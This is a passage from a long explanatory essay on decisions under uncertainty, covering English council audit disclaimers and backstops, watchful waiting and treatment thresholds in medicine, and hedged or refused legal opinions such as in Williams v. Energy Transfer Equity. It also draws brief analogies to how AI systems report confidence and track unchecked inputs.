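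When a body submits no data, the Treasury estimates the missing figures from that body's last submission. The NAO warns that these estimates become less precise the longer the body goes without submitting. The Treasury estimates that missing data caused the 2024/25 accounts to overstate net liabilities by £59.2 billion. The NAO's head, Gareth Davies, still calls the accounts a "useful tool", and the NAO continues to give separate opinions on central government departments.

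The same thing can happen when one AI system builds on the findings of others. If one system abstains and the next fills the gap with an old value or a guess, the final answer may look complete. The last system needs a record of which of its inputs nobody checked.

### Rebuilding assurance

Once auditors have disclaimed, a normal audit the next year isn't enough to restore a clean opinion. LARRIG 05 tells auditors who need several years to get there to give the council a plan setting out the extra work and how long they expect it to take. North West Leicestershire District Council's *External Audit Building Back Assurance* describes one such programme, under a new auditor whose predecessor had issued disclaimers for 2021/22 and 2022/23.

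The detailed method is in NAO's *LARRIG 06 Special considerations for rebuilding assurance for specified balances* (2025). It leaves much to the auditor's judgment, but comes to roughly eight steps:

1. **Check that there are accounts to audit.** The council's chief finance officer should be able to certify the draft accounts as true and fair. If the officer excludes some areas, the auditor may have to stop until the council fixes them or the backstop arrives. An auditor who carries on could end up helping to prepare the accounts they are supposed to judge.
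2. **Look for trouble in the unaudited years.** Nobody can go back and watch the council's controls at work, so the auditor reads internal audit and budget reports, compares the ledger with the published accounts, and asks whether key staff left or computer systems changed.
3. **Rate the risk in each opening balance.** The risk is higher where many kinds of transaction feed into a balance, or where managers have a motive to inflate it. A council short of money has a motive to overstate its spendable reserves.
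4. **Decide what size of error matters.** The auditor may not use a looser materiality figure for opening reserves than for the rest of the accounts. After several disclaimed years, it may be sensible to test to a tighter one.
5. **Match the testing to the risk.** A trivial reserve may need no detailed tests, while a high-risk one needs tests designed for the particular danger.
6. **Prove the total.** Reserves equal assets minus liabilities. If the auditor has verified year-end assets of £500 million and liabilities of £300 million, closing reserves must be £200 million. If the year's verified movements added £10 million, opening reserves must have been £190 million.
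7. **Check the split.** The total doesn't show how much the council can spend. Some reserves have a counterpart elsewhere, as the pension reserve usually mirrors the pension asset or liability. For others, the auditor may need to test the movements since the last clean accounts.
8. **Decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.** What remains is mainly the general fund and the housing account. If the risk is still too high, the auditor tests old transactions from the disclaimed years.

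Two of the NAO's case studies show how much the last step can vary. One council has two disclaimed years, steady controls and a good record, so its auditor may need to do little or no testing of old transactions. The other has four disclaimed years, a new finance chief, inconsistent accounts and no staff free to answer questions. Its auditor may have no alternative to testing old transactions, and the council's inability to answer questions may itself be grounds for another disclaimer.

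Some of the evidence auditors need becomes available only with time. Councils may revalue their property in stages over up to five years, so an auditor may do better to wait for new valuations than to test old ones. Actuaries value council pension schemes every three years, and a council with disclaimers for both 2022/23 and 2023/24 probably can't regain assurance over its pension figures before its 2025/26 accounts. The NAO accepts that where records no longer exist, following auditing standards may never be enough to restore assurance.

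In December 2025 the NAO also encouraged auditors to reconsider when a disclaimer was necessary. Its *SGN 05 Forming audit opinions* (2025) covers councils where the only remaining doubt is how reserves are split between spendable and unspendable. It suggests that a qualified opinion may be more informative than a disclaimer, partly because councillors and residents have other sources, such as budget reports. This is reasonable for readers who would otherwise get no opinion. But EY points out that an error in the split can make a council look financially stronger than it is, and the Financial Reporting Council declined to say whether audits that follow the guidance comply with auditing standards. Backstop-related qualified opinions rose from 8 to 43 at the deadline about ten weeks after the guidance came out, so some of the rise may reflect a change in how auditors classified gaps, as well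 as better evidence.

### Timeliness and assurance

The backstops did restore timeliness. By 31 August 2025, 99% of bodies had published opinions for all years up to 2022/23, according to McGovern (2025). The share published by the deadline rose from 84% at the first backstop to 87% at the second and over 91% at the third. The government argues that it had no workable alternative and that auditors could concentrate on recent accounts, where assurance is most useful. Alison Ring, ICAEW's public sector director, agrees in its *Hundreds of local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* that the dates were needed to reset the system.

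EY accepts that the policy cleared the backlog, but says it did so "at the cost of assurance". It warns that officials could mistake a signed opinion for accountability, and wants them to measure success by how many councils move from disclaimers to qualified and then clean opinions.

For the oldest accounts, the government probably made the right choice. Few people in 2024 needed an audited balance sheet from 2016. Disclaimers do much more harm in recent years, because later accounts start from those years' closing figures. The government was also too optimistic about how quickly auditors could rebuild assurance over these figures. It had hoped to confine most backstop disclaimers to 2023/24 and 2024/25. In November 2025 McGovern told audit firms in *Rebuilding of audit assurance* (2025) that they had done much less rebuilding work than hoped, and that more councils than expected were in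 the highest-risk group, where recovery is unlikely under current standards. Many councils will now get disclaimers for 2025/26 and 2026/27 too, and the government aims to clear them by the end of 2027/28.

Bill Butler, who chairs both PSAA and the new Local Audit Office, told MPs in June 2026 that the system had left "intensive care" but was still in "high dependency" (Lepper, 2026, *Survey reveals audit still struggling*). The Local Audit Office opened around the start of December 2026, and ministers can ask it to examine councils that are persistently late (Eichler, 2026, *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*). The office takes over the backstop programme in April 2027. *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026), from MHCLG, the ministry responsible for councils, proposes adding publication deadlines for 2028/29 and 2029/30, so fixed deadlines will probably continue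 after the emergency that led to them is over.

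## Watchful waiting in medicine

In watchful waiting, a doctor postpones a diagnosis, a test or a treatment and uses new evidence from the course of the illness to decide what to do next. Such evidence usually appears while the doctor waits. A doctor who can't yet tell what is wrong with a patient can often choose when to decide, whereas an English council's auditor has to sign a report by the backstop date, even if the audit is unfinished.

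In *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up*, Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues (2022) point out that most primary care consultations end without a definitive diagnosis. If general practitioners (GPs) sent all of these patients to specialists, they would overwhelm hospitals and expose many healthy people to tests that can do harm.

A doctor might give the patient with the five-day cough a plan with a time limit, warning signs and a next step. The doctor says that the cough is probably caused by a virus and should be gone in two weeks. If it isn't, the patient should book another appointment, and the doctor will order an X-ray. If the patient coughs up blood or becomes short of breath, they should come back the same day.

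A doctor who says only "let's see how it goes" may have the same diagnosis in mind as one who gives the patient a plan that includes how long the cough should last. Both patients go home without a test or medicine, and usually both get better. But if the cough is still there on day twenty-five, the patient with a plan knows it has lasted too long, while the patient without one may assume the doctor expected this. Delay without a plan is close to neglect, even if the doctor was right that the X-ray could wait.

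In active surveillance, the doctor already knows what the disease is. A man might have a small prostate cancer that may never grow enough to hurt him, so his doctors postpone treatment and test him on a schedule. Many writers use "active surveillance" and "watchful waiting" interchangeably, and *Living with Cancer under watch and wait* (Boutry, Covington and colleagues, 2026), a review of patients' experiences, does the same. In practice, the clinic calls the patient in for tests under active surveillance, while under watchful waiting the patient usually has to notice that something is wrong and come back.

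### Neighbour's three questions

Roger Neighbour, a British GP, described in 1987 how to wait safely and called the method safety-netting. He proposed that doctors ask themselves three questions whenever they make a preliminary diagnosis:

- **"If I'm right, what do I expect to happen?"** A cough caused by a virus should fade within about two weeks.
- **"How will I know if I am wrong?"** The cough will last longer than that, or the patient will develop symptoms that a simple virus doesn't explain.
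- **"What would I do then?"** The doctor would examine the patient again and order an X-ray.

A doctor who can't say what would show that they were wrong has little reason to wait. If the harmless illness and the serious one will still look the same in two weeks, the delay won't provide any evidence about which illness the patient has.

Friedemann Smith and colleagues used 95 documents to work out what doctors should tell patients when advising watchful waiting. The doctor should explain the likely cause and how uncertain it is, why there is no test today, how patients can look after themselves, which symptoms should worry them and when, and where to go for help. Patients also need written advice to take home, though a leaflet doesn't replace the conversation. Showing parents how to press a glass against a rash to check for meningitis worked better than describing it. The doctor should record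 the advice in enough detail for a colleague to follow it up.

Only two of the 95 documents were randomised trials, and more than half of the research articles were qualitative studies. The review is therefore better evidence of what patients understand and want than of how much harm safety-netting prevents.

Doctors often give incomplete follow-up advice. In *How is diagnostic uncertainty communicated and managed in real world primary care*, Russell, Boswell and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings of British GPs with patients aged 50 or over. In 56% of cases the GP gave no timescale for coming back, and in 91% the GP left it to the patient to arrange any further consultation. GPs usually announced the plan and asked the patient only to agree, then often turned back to the computer.

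In *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process*, Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) asked 36 hospital doctors what they would tell the patients in three written cases. The doctors gave some safety-netting advice in 78 of the 108 responses, but 67 of those included no timescale. One case was a man with a sudden severe headache and a normal brain scan. Twenty-nine doctors told him when to seek help, but only one explained that he could still have a bleed around the brain. Some doctors worried that saying such things would frighten patients or bring them back needlessly. Doctors may speak differently to an interviewer than to a patient, but timescales are also often missing from the recordings of real consultations.

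### The treatment threshold

Neighbour's questions don't settle how likely a serious illness has to be before the doctor should treat it. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* traces the standard answer to a 1975 paper by the American doctors Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates that answer using *B*, the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease compared with leaving that patient untreated, and *H*, the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have it.

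If *p* is the probability of disease, treatment has an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. The benefit is larger when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

This applies the same kind of reasoning as Chow's cost rule to the choice between treating and not treating. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) give the example of a treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm, which puts the threshold at 10%. If the benefit and harm were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

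The threshold can therefore be far below 50%. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. Before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, they want to be nearly certain that it is cancer.

The threshold also varies between patients. If a patient minds the side effects twice as much as the doctor assumed, *H* doubles and a 10% threshold rises to about 18%. Doctors seem to follow this rule roughly. In the 2014 study, 41 participants, nearly all of them practising doctors, read cases about lung clots and leukaemia, and fewer chose to treat as the threshold rose. A model that combined calculation with anticipated regret matched their choices better than one that used calculation alone.

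The formula assumes that the doctor cannot learn more about the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, adds the option of a test, which gives two thresholds. When the disease is very unlikely, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would not make treatment worthwhile. When it is very likely, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two thresholds, a test is useful because its result could change the decision, and waiting can take the place of the test.

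### Time as a test

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same symptoms, and 5% of them have a serious illness. The treatment threshold is 10%, so the doctor shouldn't treat them yet. Within a week, the symptoms clear up in 80% of the harmless cases but only 10% of the serious ones.

| | Harmless | Serious | Total | Chance of serious illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
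| Symptoms gone after a week | 760 | 5 | 765 | 0.7% |
| Symptoms still present after a week | 190 | 45 | 235 | 19% |

After a week, the doctor can distinguish between patients who couldn't be told apart at first. Those who still have symptoms now have a chance of serious illness well above the threshold for treatment, while those who have recovered are far below it. Most of the patients who come back still have nothing serious, so a doctor can truthfully tell them that the illness is probably harmless but should now be treated anyway.

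So far the example has assumed that the delay does no harm. To include that harm, we can count the harm of treating a harmless case as 1 point and the benefit of treating a serious one as 9, which gives the 10% threshold. Treating all 1,000 patients at the first visit gains 450 points and loses 950, for a net loss of 500. Waiting a week and treating only the 235 with symptoms gains 405 and loses 190, for a net gain of 215.

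If a week's delay makes treatment slightly less effective, so that each serious case gains 8 points instead of 9, the net gain falls to 170. Waiting is still clearly better than treating everyone or no one. But if the illness moves so fast that treatment after a week is worth only 3 points, the doctor learns who is probably ill too late to help them much, and the plan has a net loss of 55. By then the treatment threshold has risen to 25%, so even a 19% chance no longer justifies treatment.

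The time limit therefore has to suit the serious illness as well as the harmless one. Two weeks may be a sensible time to wait for a cough to clear up, but it is far too long for suspected meningitis. A shorter wait does less damage, but it also provides less evidence, because fewer of the harmless cases will have cleared up.

A blood test exactly as accurate as the week's wait would sort the patients on the first day. If the delay does 1 point of harm for each of the 45 serious cases treated late, the test is better only if its burdens total less than 45 points across all 1,000 patients. These burdens can be considerable. *Added value and cascade effects of inflammatory marker tests*, a study of British primary care, estimates that 1,000 tests for signs of inflammation produce 236 false positives. Over the next six months, these lead to 710 extra GP appointments, 229 appointments for more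 blood tests and 24 referrals.

### Waiting compared with immediate blood tests

van Bokhoven, Koch and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of watchful waiting compared to immediate test ordering instructions*, tested whether GPs could put this into practice. Their Dutch trial enrolled adults with fatigue, itching, changes in weight, or abdominal, muscle or joint complaints that the GP couldn't explain after taking a history and examining them. By a rough estimate, fewer than 5% of such patients have a physical disease behind the complaint. GPs left out anyone whose condition alarmed them.

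The researchers randomised whole practices, so that no GP had to switch between methods. They told one group of GPs to order blood tests at once, and two groups to wait four weeks. GPs in one of the waiting groups also had two training sessions and a visit to their practice. The results cover 498 patients of 63 GPs.

| | Test at once | Wait | Wait, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 229 | 95 | 174 |
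| Tested at the first visit | 92% | 14% | 16% |
| Asked to return if no better | 67% | 89% | 83% |

GPs who had been told to wait mostly did so, and the training made no detectable difference. When they ordered tests anyway, their reasons were a sense of alarm, something in the patient's history or examination, or a request from the patient or family.

Waiting also seems to have prevented most of the tests instead of just postponing them. Only 52 patients in the whole trial returned after about four weeks, and van Bokhoven and colleagues report that GPs then ordered tests for six of those in the waiting groups.

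The trial measured what doctors did, so it can't show that waiting was safe. That would require data on how many serious illnesses the doctors in each group missed and how much harm the delays caused. With fewer than 500 patients and so little disease among them, even a large difference in harm could easily have gone unnoticed.

The low number of returning patients is also hard to interpret. Many had presumably recovered, but van Bokhoven and colleagues note that unexplained complaints often last longer than four weeks, and that many patients stay away because they have found a way to live with them. If only half of the patients who still have symptoms come back in the worked example, about 3% of those the doctor doesn't hear from have a serious illness, compared with under 1% of those whose symptoms have gone. Not hearing from a patient is therefore some evidence of recovery, but much weaker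 evidence than a phone call to say that the symptoms have gone.

Patients didn't seem to mind waiting. *Influence of Watchful Waiting on Satisfaction and Anxiety Among Patients Seeking Care* (2009) covers the same 498 patients, and HealthDay's *Patients May Be OK With Watchful Waiting Over Tests* reports that waiting was not associated with more anxiety or less satisfaction. However, the researchers deliberately didn't tell patients in the waiting groups that blood tests were possible. Patients who know about a test and don't get it may be less satisfied.

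### Fifteen years of monitoring prostate cancer

The evidence on outcomes is much better for active surveillance of early prostate cancer. The British ProtecT trial enrolled 1,643 men aged 50 to 69 whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate. It randomly assigned them to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) report the results after a median follow-up of 15 years.

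| | Active monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men assigned | 545 | 553 | 545 |
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy by the end | 333 (61.1%) | 500 (90.4%) | 504 (92.5%) |

Doctors monitored each man by measuring his level of PSA, a protein in the blood that tends to rise as the cancer grows, every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that. A rise of 50% within a year triggered a review, as did any concern the man or his doctor had. The review could lead to more tests, treatment or further monitoring.

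The differences in deaths from prostate cancer were small enough to be due to chance, but 45 deaths are too few to show that the three options are equally safe. Compared with monitoring, surgery could plausibly have cut the death rate by more than two-thirds or raised it by more than a third.

The cancer spread in about twice as many men under monitoring as under surgery or radiotherapy. Hamdy and colleagues had expected the extra spread they saw at ten years to lead to more deaths by fifteen, but it didn't. It might still do so later, which matters more to a man of 52 than to one of 69. But Cancer World reports that surgery and radiotherapy can damage urinary and sexual function for up to 12 years.

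These men certainly had cancer, so the probability of disease can't determine whether to treat them. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2018) instead use the risk of a bad outcome without treatment. The doctor should treat when that risk is greater than the harm of treatment divided by the share of bad outcomes it prevents. For example, if a treatment prevents half of all deaths from a disease and causes harm as bad as death in 2% of patients, it is worthwhile only for patients whose risk of dying without it is above 4%.

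Even if the lower death rate after surgery were real, it would amount to about nine fewer deaths from prostate cancer per 1,000 men over 15 years. Some men would accept years of side effects for that and others wouldn't, so the choice depends heavily on what each man values.

Most men in the monitoring group eventually had surgery or radiotherapy, so monitoring postponed their treatment. But 133 men, about a quarter of the group, were alive at the end and had never been treated for their cancer. Nobody could have confidently identified those men at the start. The result also depends on how slowly most early prostate cancers grow, so it does not justify monitoring faster-growing ones.

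### What malpractice claims show

Trials enrol selected patients and follow them closely, so they show little about how waiting goes wrong in ordinary general practice. In *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients’ and physicians’ perceptions*, Jacobse, Rijkels-Otters and colleagues (2025) examined 1,477 closed claims about diagnosis that patients had filed against Dutch GPs between 2012 and 2020. They identified 261 in which the diagnosis was uncertain and the GP had more than one reasonable option, and read the full files of 90.

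In 137 of the 261 claims, the patient complained that the GP had left out a test. Only 18 complained about an unnecessary or incorrect one. The most common missed or delayed diagnosis was a fracture, with 128 claims, followed by cancer with 27.

Some patients complained of false reassurance. Their GP had sounded certain that the cause was harmless, and they thought the GP should have told them that the evidence only made this likely. Friedemann Smith and colleagues describe the same problem in research on late cancer diagnoses, where patients felt dismissed because the GP hadn't mentioned other possible causes or what to do if the symptom persisted.

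Other patients said that their GP had arranged no follow-up, or had never told them which alarm signs meant they should return. One hadn't known to return if the symptoms persisted, and "went on with that fracture for a very long time". The GPs in these disputes often defended waiting as a sound way to reach a diagnosis, provided that the patient knew the alarm signs and had follow-up. The patients often complained that these conditions hadn't been met.

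A normal test result could also be falsely reassuring. One patient with chronic back pain had a normal X-ray, and doctors later found cancer that had already spread. Patients in such cases thought their persistent symptoms should have made the GP reconsider, while GPs pointed to the normal result.

Doctors and patients often gave contradictory accounts of the same consultation, which is a good reason to write the advice down. The contradictions also mean that some of these patients may have received a warning but forgotten or not understood it.

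The claims can't show how often waiting fails, because nobody knows how many times these GPs waited and the patient recovered. Jacobse and colleagues also included claims whether or not the GP was liable. Claims probably make waiting look worse than testing, because a patient with a missed fracture is likely to blame the GP, while someone who spends months on follow-up appointments after a false positive may be grateful that the doctor was thorough.

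### When waiting is safe

Waiting is safe only if the serious illness is unlikely to do lasting damage before the review. Both trials screened for this. The Dutch GPs left out patients who alarmed them, and ProtecT enrolled only men with localised cancer, so neither result supports waiting when a warning sign is already present.

The patient has to be able to carry out the plan. Russell and colleagues recommend giving a definite date and checking that the patient is comfortable with the responsibility and can repeat what they have agreed to do. Someone who lives alone, is confused or fears bothering the doctor may need an appointment booked in advance. Delayed prescribing makes the next step easier, because the patient takes home a prescription for antibiotics but starts them only if the symptoms last beyond a set time or become severe enough.

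Relying on patients to worry at the right moment is risky. In *Alignment between the patient's cancer worry and the GP's cancer suspicion*, a Danish study of people with cancer, in 28% of cases the GP had suspected a serious illness but the patient wasn't worried. These patients waited longer for a referral, perhaps because the GP took their calm as a reason to wait. A GP who suspects a serious illness should therefore set the review date rather than leave it to the patient.

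Someone also has to notice when a patient doesn't come back. *Harnessing the Electronic Health Care Record to Optimize Patient Safety* (Black, Bhuiya and colleagues, 2022) describes software that alerts the doctor when a patient misses the expected date. There is little evidence that such tools prevent late diagnoses. One evaluation of a British product found that cancer detection had increased, but a later independent evaluation found limited evidence of improvement. An AI system that answers a question once and keeps no record could give the patient the same date and warning signs, but it would not detect that the patient hadn't returned.

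Finally, whoever sees the patient next has to know about the wait. Dutch patients are registered with one practice, and van Bokhoven and colleagues doubt that waiting would work as well where people see a different doctor at each visit. In the worked example, a patient who returns after a week has a 19% chance of serious illness. A new doctor without the notes may take this for a first visit, estimate the chance at 5%, which is below the treatment threshold, and tell the patient to wait another week. Black and colleagues found that none of the leading tools could alert a doctor to a patient who keeps coming back with the same problem.

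## Graded, qualified and refused legal opinions

A doctor can often diagnose an illness by waiting to see how it develops, but a lawyer can rarely learn what an unsettled law means by waiting. Two merging companies with an unsettled tax question, for example, might wait years for a court to rule on a similar deal. Their lawyers can say how strong the tax position is, give an opinion that depends on stated assumptions, or refuse to give one.

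### What a closing opinion covers

Suppose a bank has agreed to lend a company $20 million. Before paying, the bank wants the company's law firm to state that the company has the power to borrow and that the bank can enforce the loan agreement. Lawyers call this statement a closing opinion, because the bank doesn't have to complete, or "close", the deal without it. The law firm works for the company, but the bank relies on the opinion.

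The Joint Committee on Statement of Opinion Practices (2017) describes how American lawyers usually give and read these opinions. Only the bank and anyone else the firm has expressly authorised may rely on the opinion. The bank doesn't ordinarily have to check it, but can't rely on an opinion it knows is wrong. The firm is giving its professional judgment, not guaranteeing what a court would decide, and has no duty to update the opinion if the law later changes.

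An auditor who qualifies an opinion is warning readers that something may be wrong with the accounts. Qualified legal opinions are much more ordinary, because nearly every closing opinion has assumptions, exceptions and limits. Assumptions cover facts that the lawyers haven't checked, such as whether the signatures are genuine. Exceptions exclude particular outcomes. For example, a law firm that gives a bank an opinion on a loan is not promising that the bank could enforce the loan in full if the borrower went bankrupt, even if the letter doesn't mention bankruptcy. Limits determine which law the opinion covers. An opinion on New York law doesn't cover Texas law, and it covers tax law only if the firm expressly includes it.

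Lawyers don't have to state routine assumptions, but they may not rely on an unstated assumption they know is false. They may rely on a stated assumption that is false, unless they recognise that it will mislead the bank about the question they are answering. For example, the firm might write that it assumes the company has registered the bank's mortgage, when everyone knows that registration is due next week. The bank can read this and hold back the money until the mortgage is registered.

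The lawyers also can't assume the legal conclusion they are asked to give. They may accept the company's word on a factual matter, such as that it has no other loans, but they can't base an opinion that the loan agreement is enforceable on the company's word that it is.

A closing opinion is a set of separate opinions on specific questions, so a law firm that can't give one of them can leave it out and give the rest. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give opinions on parts of them. A bank that asked for the missing opinion will notice its absence, but someone who reads the firm's letter two years later may not.

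### What tax lawyers mean by "should"

Tax lawyers hedge their answers with phrases that range from "not frivolous" to "will". *Seven Reasons To Get A Tax Opinion Before You File With IRS* (Wood, 2022) gives a percentage for most of them. CALI's textbook *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* gives its own figures for two. In *The Williams Companies, Inc. v. Energy Transfer Equity, L.P.* (Glasscock, 2016), a case about a failed merger, the judge explained the three strongest, and a tax partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins gave his firm's definition of "should".

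| Phrase | Chance of success, according to Wood | Other readings |
|---|---|---|
| Not frivolous | 10–20% | – |
| Reasonable basis | 20–25% | 10–20% (CALI) |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | About 40% (CALI) |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | At least 51% (Glasscock) |
| Should | About 60% | "Quite likely" (Glasscock); "substantial certainty" (Latham) |
| Will | Nearly assured | "Virtually certain" (Glasscock) |

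A legal opinion that a taxpayer will probably lose can still help the taxpayer avoid a penalty. American taxpayers who substantially underpay can owe a 20% penalty on top of the tax. They can usually avoid it if they had substantial authority for their position, or if they had a reasonable basis and disclosed the position to the IRS. For tax shelters, the position generally must be "more likely than not" correct.

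All these percentages are chances of winning if the IRS challenges the position. Lawyers have to ignore the chance that the IRS never audits the return. Audits are rare, so a client whose position has a 40% chance of winning has much less than a 60% chance of having to pay.

The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* explains that of the three standards used for penalties, only "more likely than not" has an official number. The regulations rank the others without specifying how far apart they are. CALI's range for "reasonable basis" is the same as Wood's for "not frivolous", although the regulations treat a reasonable basis as significantly stronger.

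The disagreement over "should" could be more expensive. Suppose a deal will cost $1 billion in tax if the lawyers are wrong. If "should" means 60%, the expected tax is $400 million. If it means "substantial certainty", or about 90%, the expected tax is $100 million. A client who relies on the word without asking what the firm means by it could misjudge the risk by a factor of four.

The ambiguity also affects refusals. Two lawyers might both think a position has a 65% chance of success. One takes "should" to mean at least 60% and gives the opinion, while the other takes it to mean at least 90% and refuses. The client gets different answers even though the lawyers agree about the law.

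An AI system that calls its answer "likely" creates the same problem. Its maker can fix this by testing the system on thousands of questions with known answers and publishing how often the answers it called "likely" were right. Tax lawyers get little feedback of this kind because few tax opinions ever reach a court.

### When a lawyer should decline

The Joint Committee's "golden rule" applies to both sides of a deal. The bank's lawyers shouldn't ask for an opinion that they wouldn't themselves give in similar circumstances. The company's lawyers should consider whether other lawyers would ordinarily give an opinion before declining one that they are competent to give. The Joint Committee also says that lawyers shouldn't have to give opinions on matters outside their expertise, such as economic forecasts, and that an opinion should be worth what it costs to prepare.

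The golden rule makes it harder to use opinions as bargaining chips. It works less well on new kinds of deals, which have no ordinary practice to compare with. It also takes the profession's habits as given, so if most lawyers are too willing to give some opinion, the rule puts pressure on careful lawyers to give it too.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 335, from 1974, covers how lawyers should handle doubtful facts when a client wants to sell shares without registering them, which is legal only in certain circumstances. The lawyer starts by asking the client for the facts and doesn't have to assume that the client is lying. If the answers are incomplete, inconsistent or suspicious, the lawyer has to ask more. If further reasonable inquiry wouldn't give the lawyer enough confidence in the facts, they should refuse to give the opinion.

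A lawyer who declines doesn't always have to explain why. Under an older version of Circular 230, the US Treasury's rules for tax advisers, certain written opinions had to cover every significant tax issue. An adviser who couldn't reach a conclusion on one had to say so and give the reasons, much as an auditor does. But advisers could avoid some of these requirements by stating prominently that the client couldn't use the advice to escape penalties. CALI asks students to consider a law firm that puts such a statement at the bottom of every e-mail, so that a warning meant for particular advice becomes boilerplate.

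The temptation to give an opinion can be strong. The same textbook describes a tax partner who made $93 million in five years from about six hundred opinions on tax shelters. Investors later sued, the firm dissolved, and criminal penalties followed.

Whether a hedged opinion is useful depends on who needs it. If a company sells the debts that its customers owe it, its auditor has to know whether creditors could claim those debts back if the company went bankrupt. In an older audit interpretation, the PCAOB (2001) lists legal wording that isn't persuasive evidence on this point. The list includes "We are unable to express an opinion", but also "it is more likely than not" and "should be considered a sale". A "should" opinion may satisfy a client with a tax problem, but it is no more useful to this auditor than a refusal.

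### Williams v. Energy Transfer Equity

In September 2015 Energy Transfer Equity (ETE), a pipeline partnership, agreed to take over a rival, Williams, in a merger worth about $38 billion. The deal had two main exchanges:

- **Cash for shares.** ETE would pay $6.05 billion to a new company, ETC, for 19% of ETC's shares. The cash would go to Williams's shareholders.
- **Assets for units.** ETC, which would have absorbed Williams, would hand Williams's assets to ETE in return for new ETE units (shares in the partnership).

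Under section 721(a) of the tax code, an owner can put assets into a partnership in return for a stake in it without paying tax, but selling the assets for cash is taxable. The companies therefore agreed that the merger could close only if Latham, ETE's tax lawyers, gave an opinion that the second exchange "should" be tax-free. Latham considered the question "fairly straightforward" and expected to give the opinion.

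Energy prices then fell, and within months ETE's units were worth between a third and a half of their earlier price. ETC's shares would follow the price of the units, so the 19% of ETC that ETE still had to buy for $6.05 billion was now worth only $2 to $3 billion. ETE badly wanted to get out of the merger.

In late March 2016 ETE's head of tax, Brad Whitehurst, told Latham he had only just realised that the deal fixed the number of ETC shares as well as the amount of cash. ETE would therefore be overpaying by $3 to $4 billion, and he worried that the IRS might treat the excess as a disguised cash payment for Williams's assets. The tax could have been around $1 billion.

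Latham's lawyers were sceptical at first, but on 11 April they concluded that they couldn't give the opinion. Cravath, a law firm working for Williams, strongly disagreed and proposed two ways of restructuring the deal. Latham decided that neither would help. By the trial in June, Latham had spent more than 1,000 hours on the question, and several other lawyers had given their own views.

| Adviser | Working for | Could a lawyer say "should"? |
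|---|---|---|
| Howard Abrams, law professor | Williams | Yes, and no reasonable tax lawyer could accept Latham's theory |
| Cravath | Williams | Yes |
| Gibson Dunn | Williams | Yes, but only a "weak should" |
| Latham | ETE | Yes at the original price, no after the fall |
| Morgan Lewis | ETE | No, whatever the price |
| Ethan Yale, law professor | ETE | No, the deal was flawed from the start |

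Glasscock took this range of views as a sign that the question was close. But every adviser in the table reached the conclusion that suited their client. This could happen on a close question if each side hired experts who already agreed with it, or if advisers tend to see things their client's way.

The merger agreement made the deal depend on Latham's own opinion, so the judge had to decide only whether Latham had refused in good faith, not who was right about the tax. He found that it had refused in good faith. Nothing in the record showed that ETE had told Latham what to conclude. Latham's partners were plainly embarrassed at having missed the problem earlier, and the judge thought the damage to the firm's reputation outweighed anything it could gain by pleasing one client. ETE obviously had a motive to escape the deal, but the judge wrote that "even a desperate man can be an honest winner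 of the lottery". The ruling left ETE free to abandon the merger, and it did so.

### The appeal and the chief justice's dissent

On appeal, Williams no longer disputed that Latham had acted in good faith. It argued that ETE had broken its promise to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to get the opinion. In *The Williams Companies, Inc. v. Energy Transfer Equity, L.P.* (Vaughn, 2017), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the result but not all of the reasoning. The majority held that ETE had to take all reasonable steps to get the opinion, not just avoid obstructing Latham, and there was evidence that it hadn't. If ETE had broken its promise, it had to prove that the breach hadn't materially contributed to Latham's refusal. The majority decided that ETE had proved this, relying mainly on a footnote in which Glasscock found no sign that ETE had contributed to Latham's decision beyond pointing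 out the problem.

Chief Justice Strine dissented. He thought the trial judge had concentrated on whether Latham's lawyer was honest, when the real question was why the lawyer couldn't give the opinion. A lawyer can sincerely arrive at "no" because of how a client has handled the matter, and Strine gave several examples of this:

- Whitehurst raised the problem only after ETE wanted to leave, and claimed not to have known a basic term of a deal whose tax he was in charge of. The trial judge never decided whether this was true.
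- ETE's main deal lawyers, at Wachtell, at first saw no problem. ETE didn't ask them to help Latham solve it.
- ETE hired Morgan Lewis to look at the question and told it not to talk to Latham.
- Williams's lawyers heard nothing for two weeks. Six days after they did, ETE announced publicly that Latham couldn't give the opinion, which made it harder for Latham to change its mind.

Strine wanted a new trial at which ETE would have to prove that its conduct hadn't changed the outcome. His argument seems stronger than the majority's. The footnote was a brief remark by a judge considering a different question, and nobody can say what Latham would have concluded if ETE had brought all the lawyers together to find a solution. But Latham did consider Cravath's two proposals, and Morgan Lewis also reached "no", by different reasoning.

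### Boardwalk: an opinion given and then attacked

In the Boardwalk case, lawyers gave the opinion that their client wanted. Loews, a large American company, controlled Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, which also had public investors. Boardwalk's general partner, a Loews company, could buy out those investors if it met certain conditions. One condition was a lawyer's opinion that Boardwalk's tax status was reasonably likely to have a "material adverse effect" on the maximum rates its pipelines could charge.

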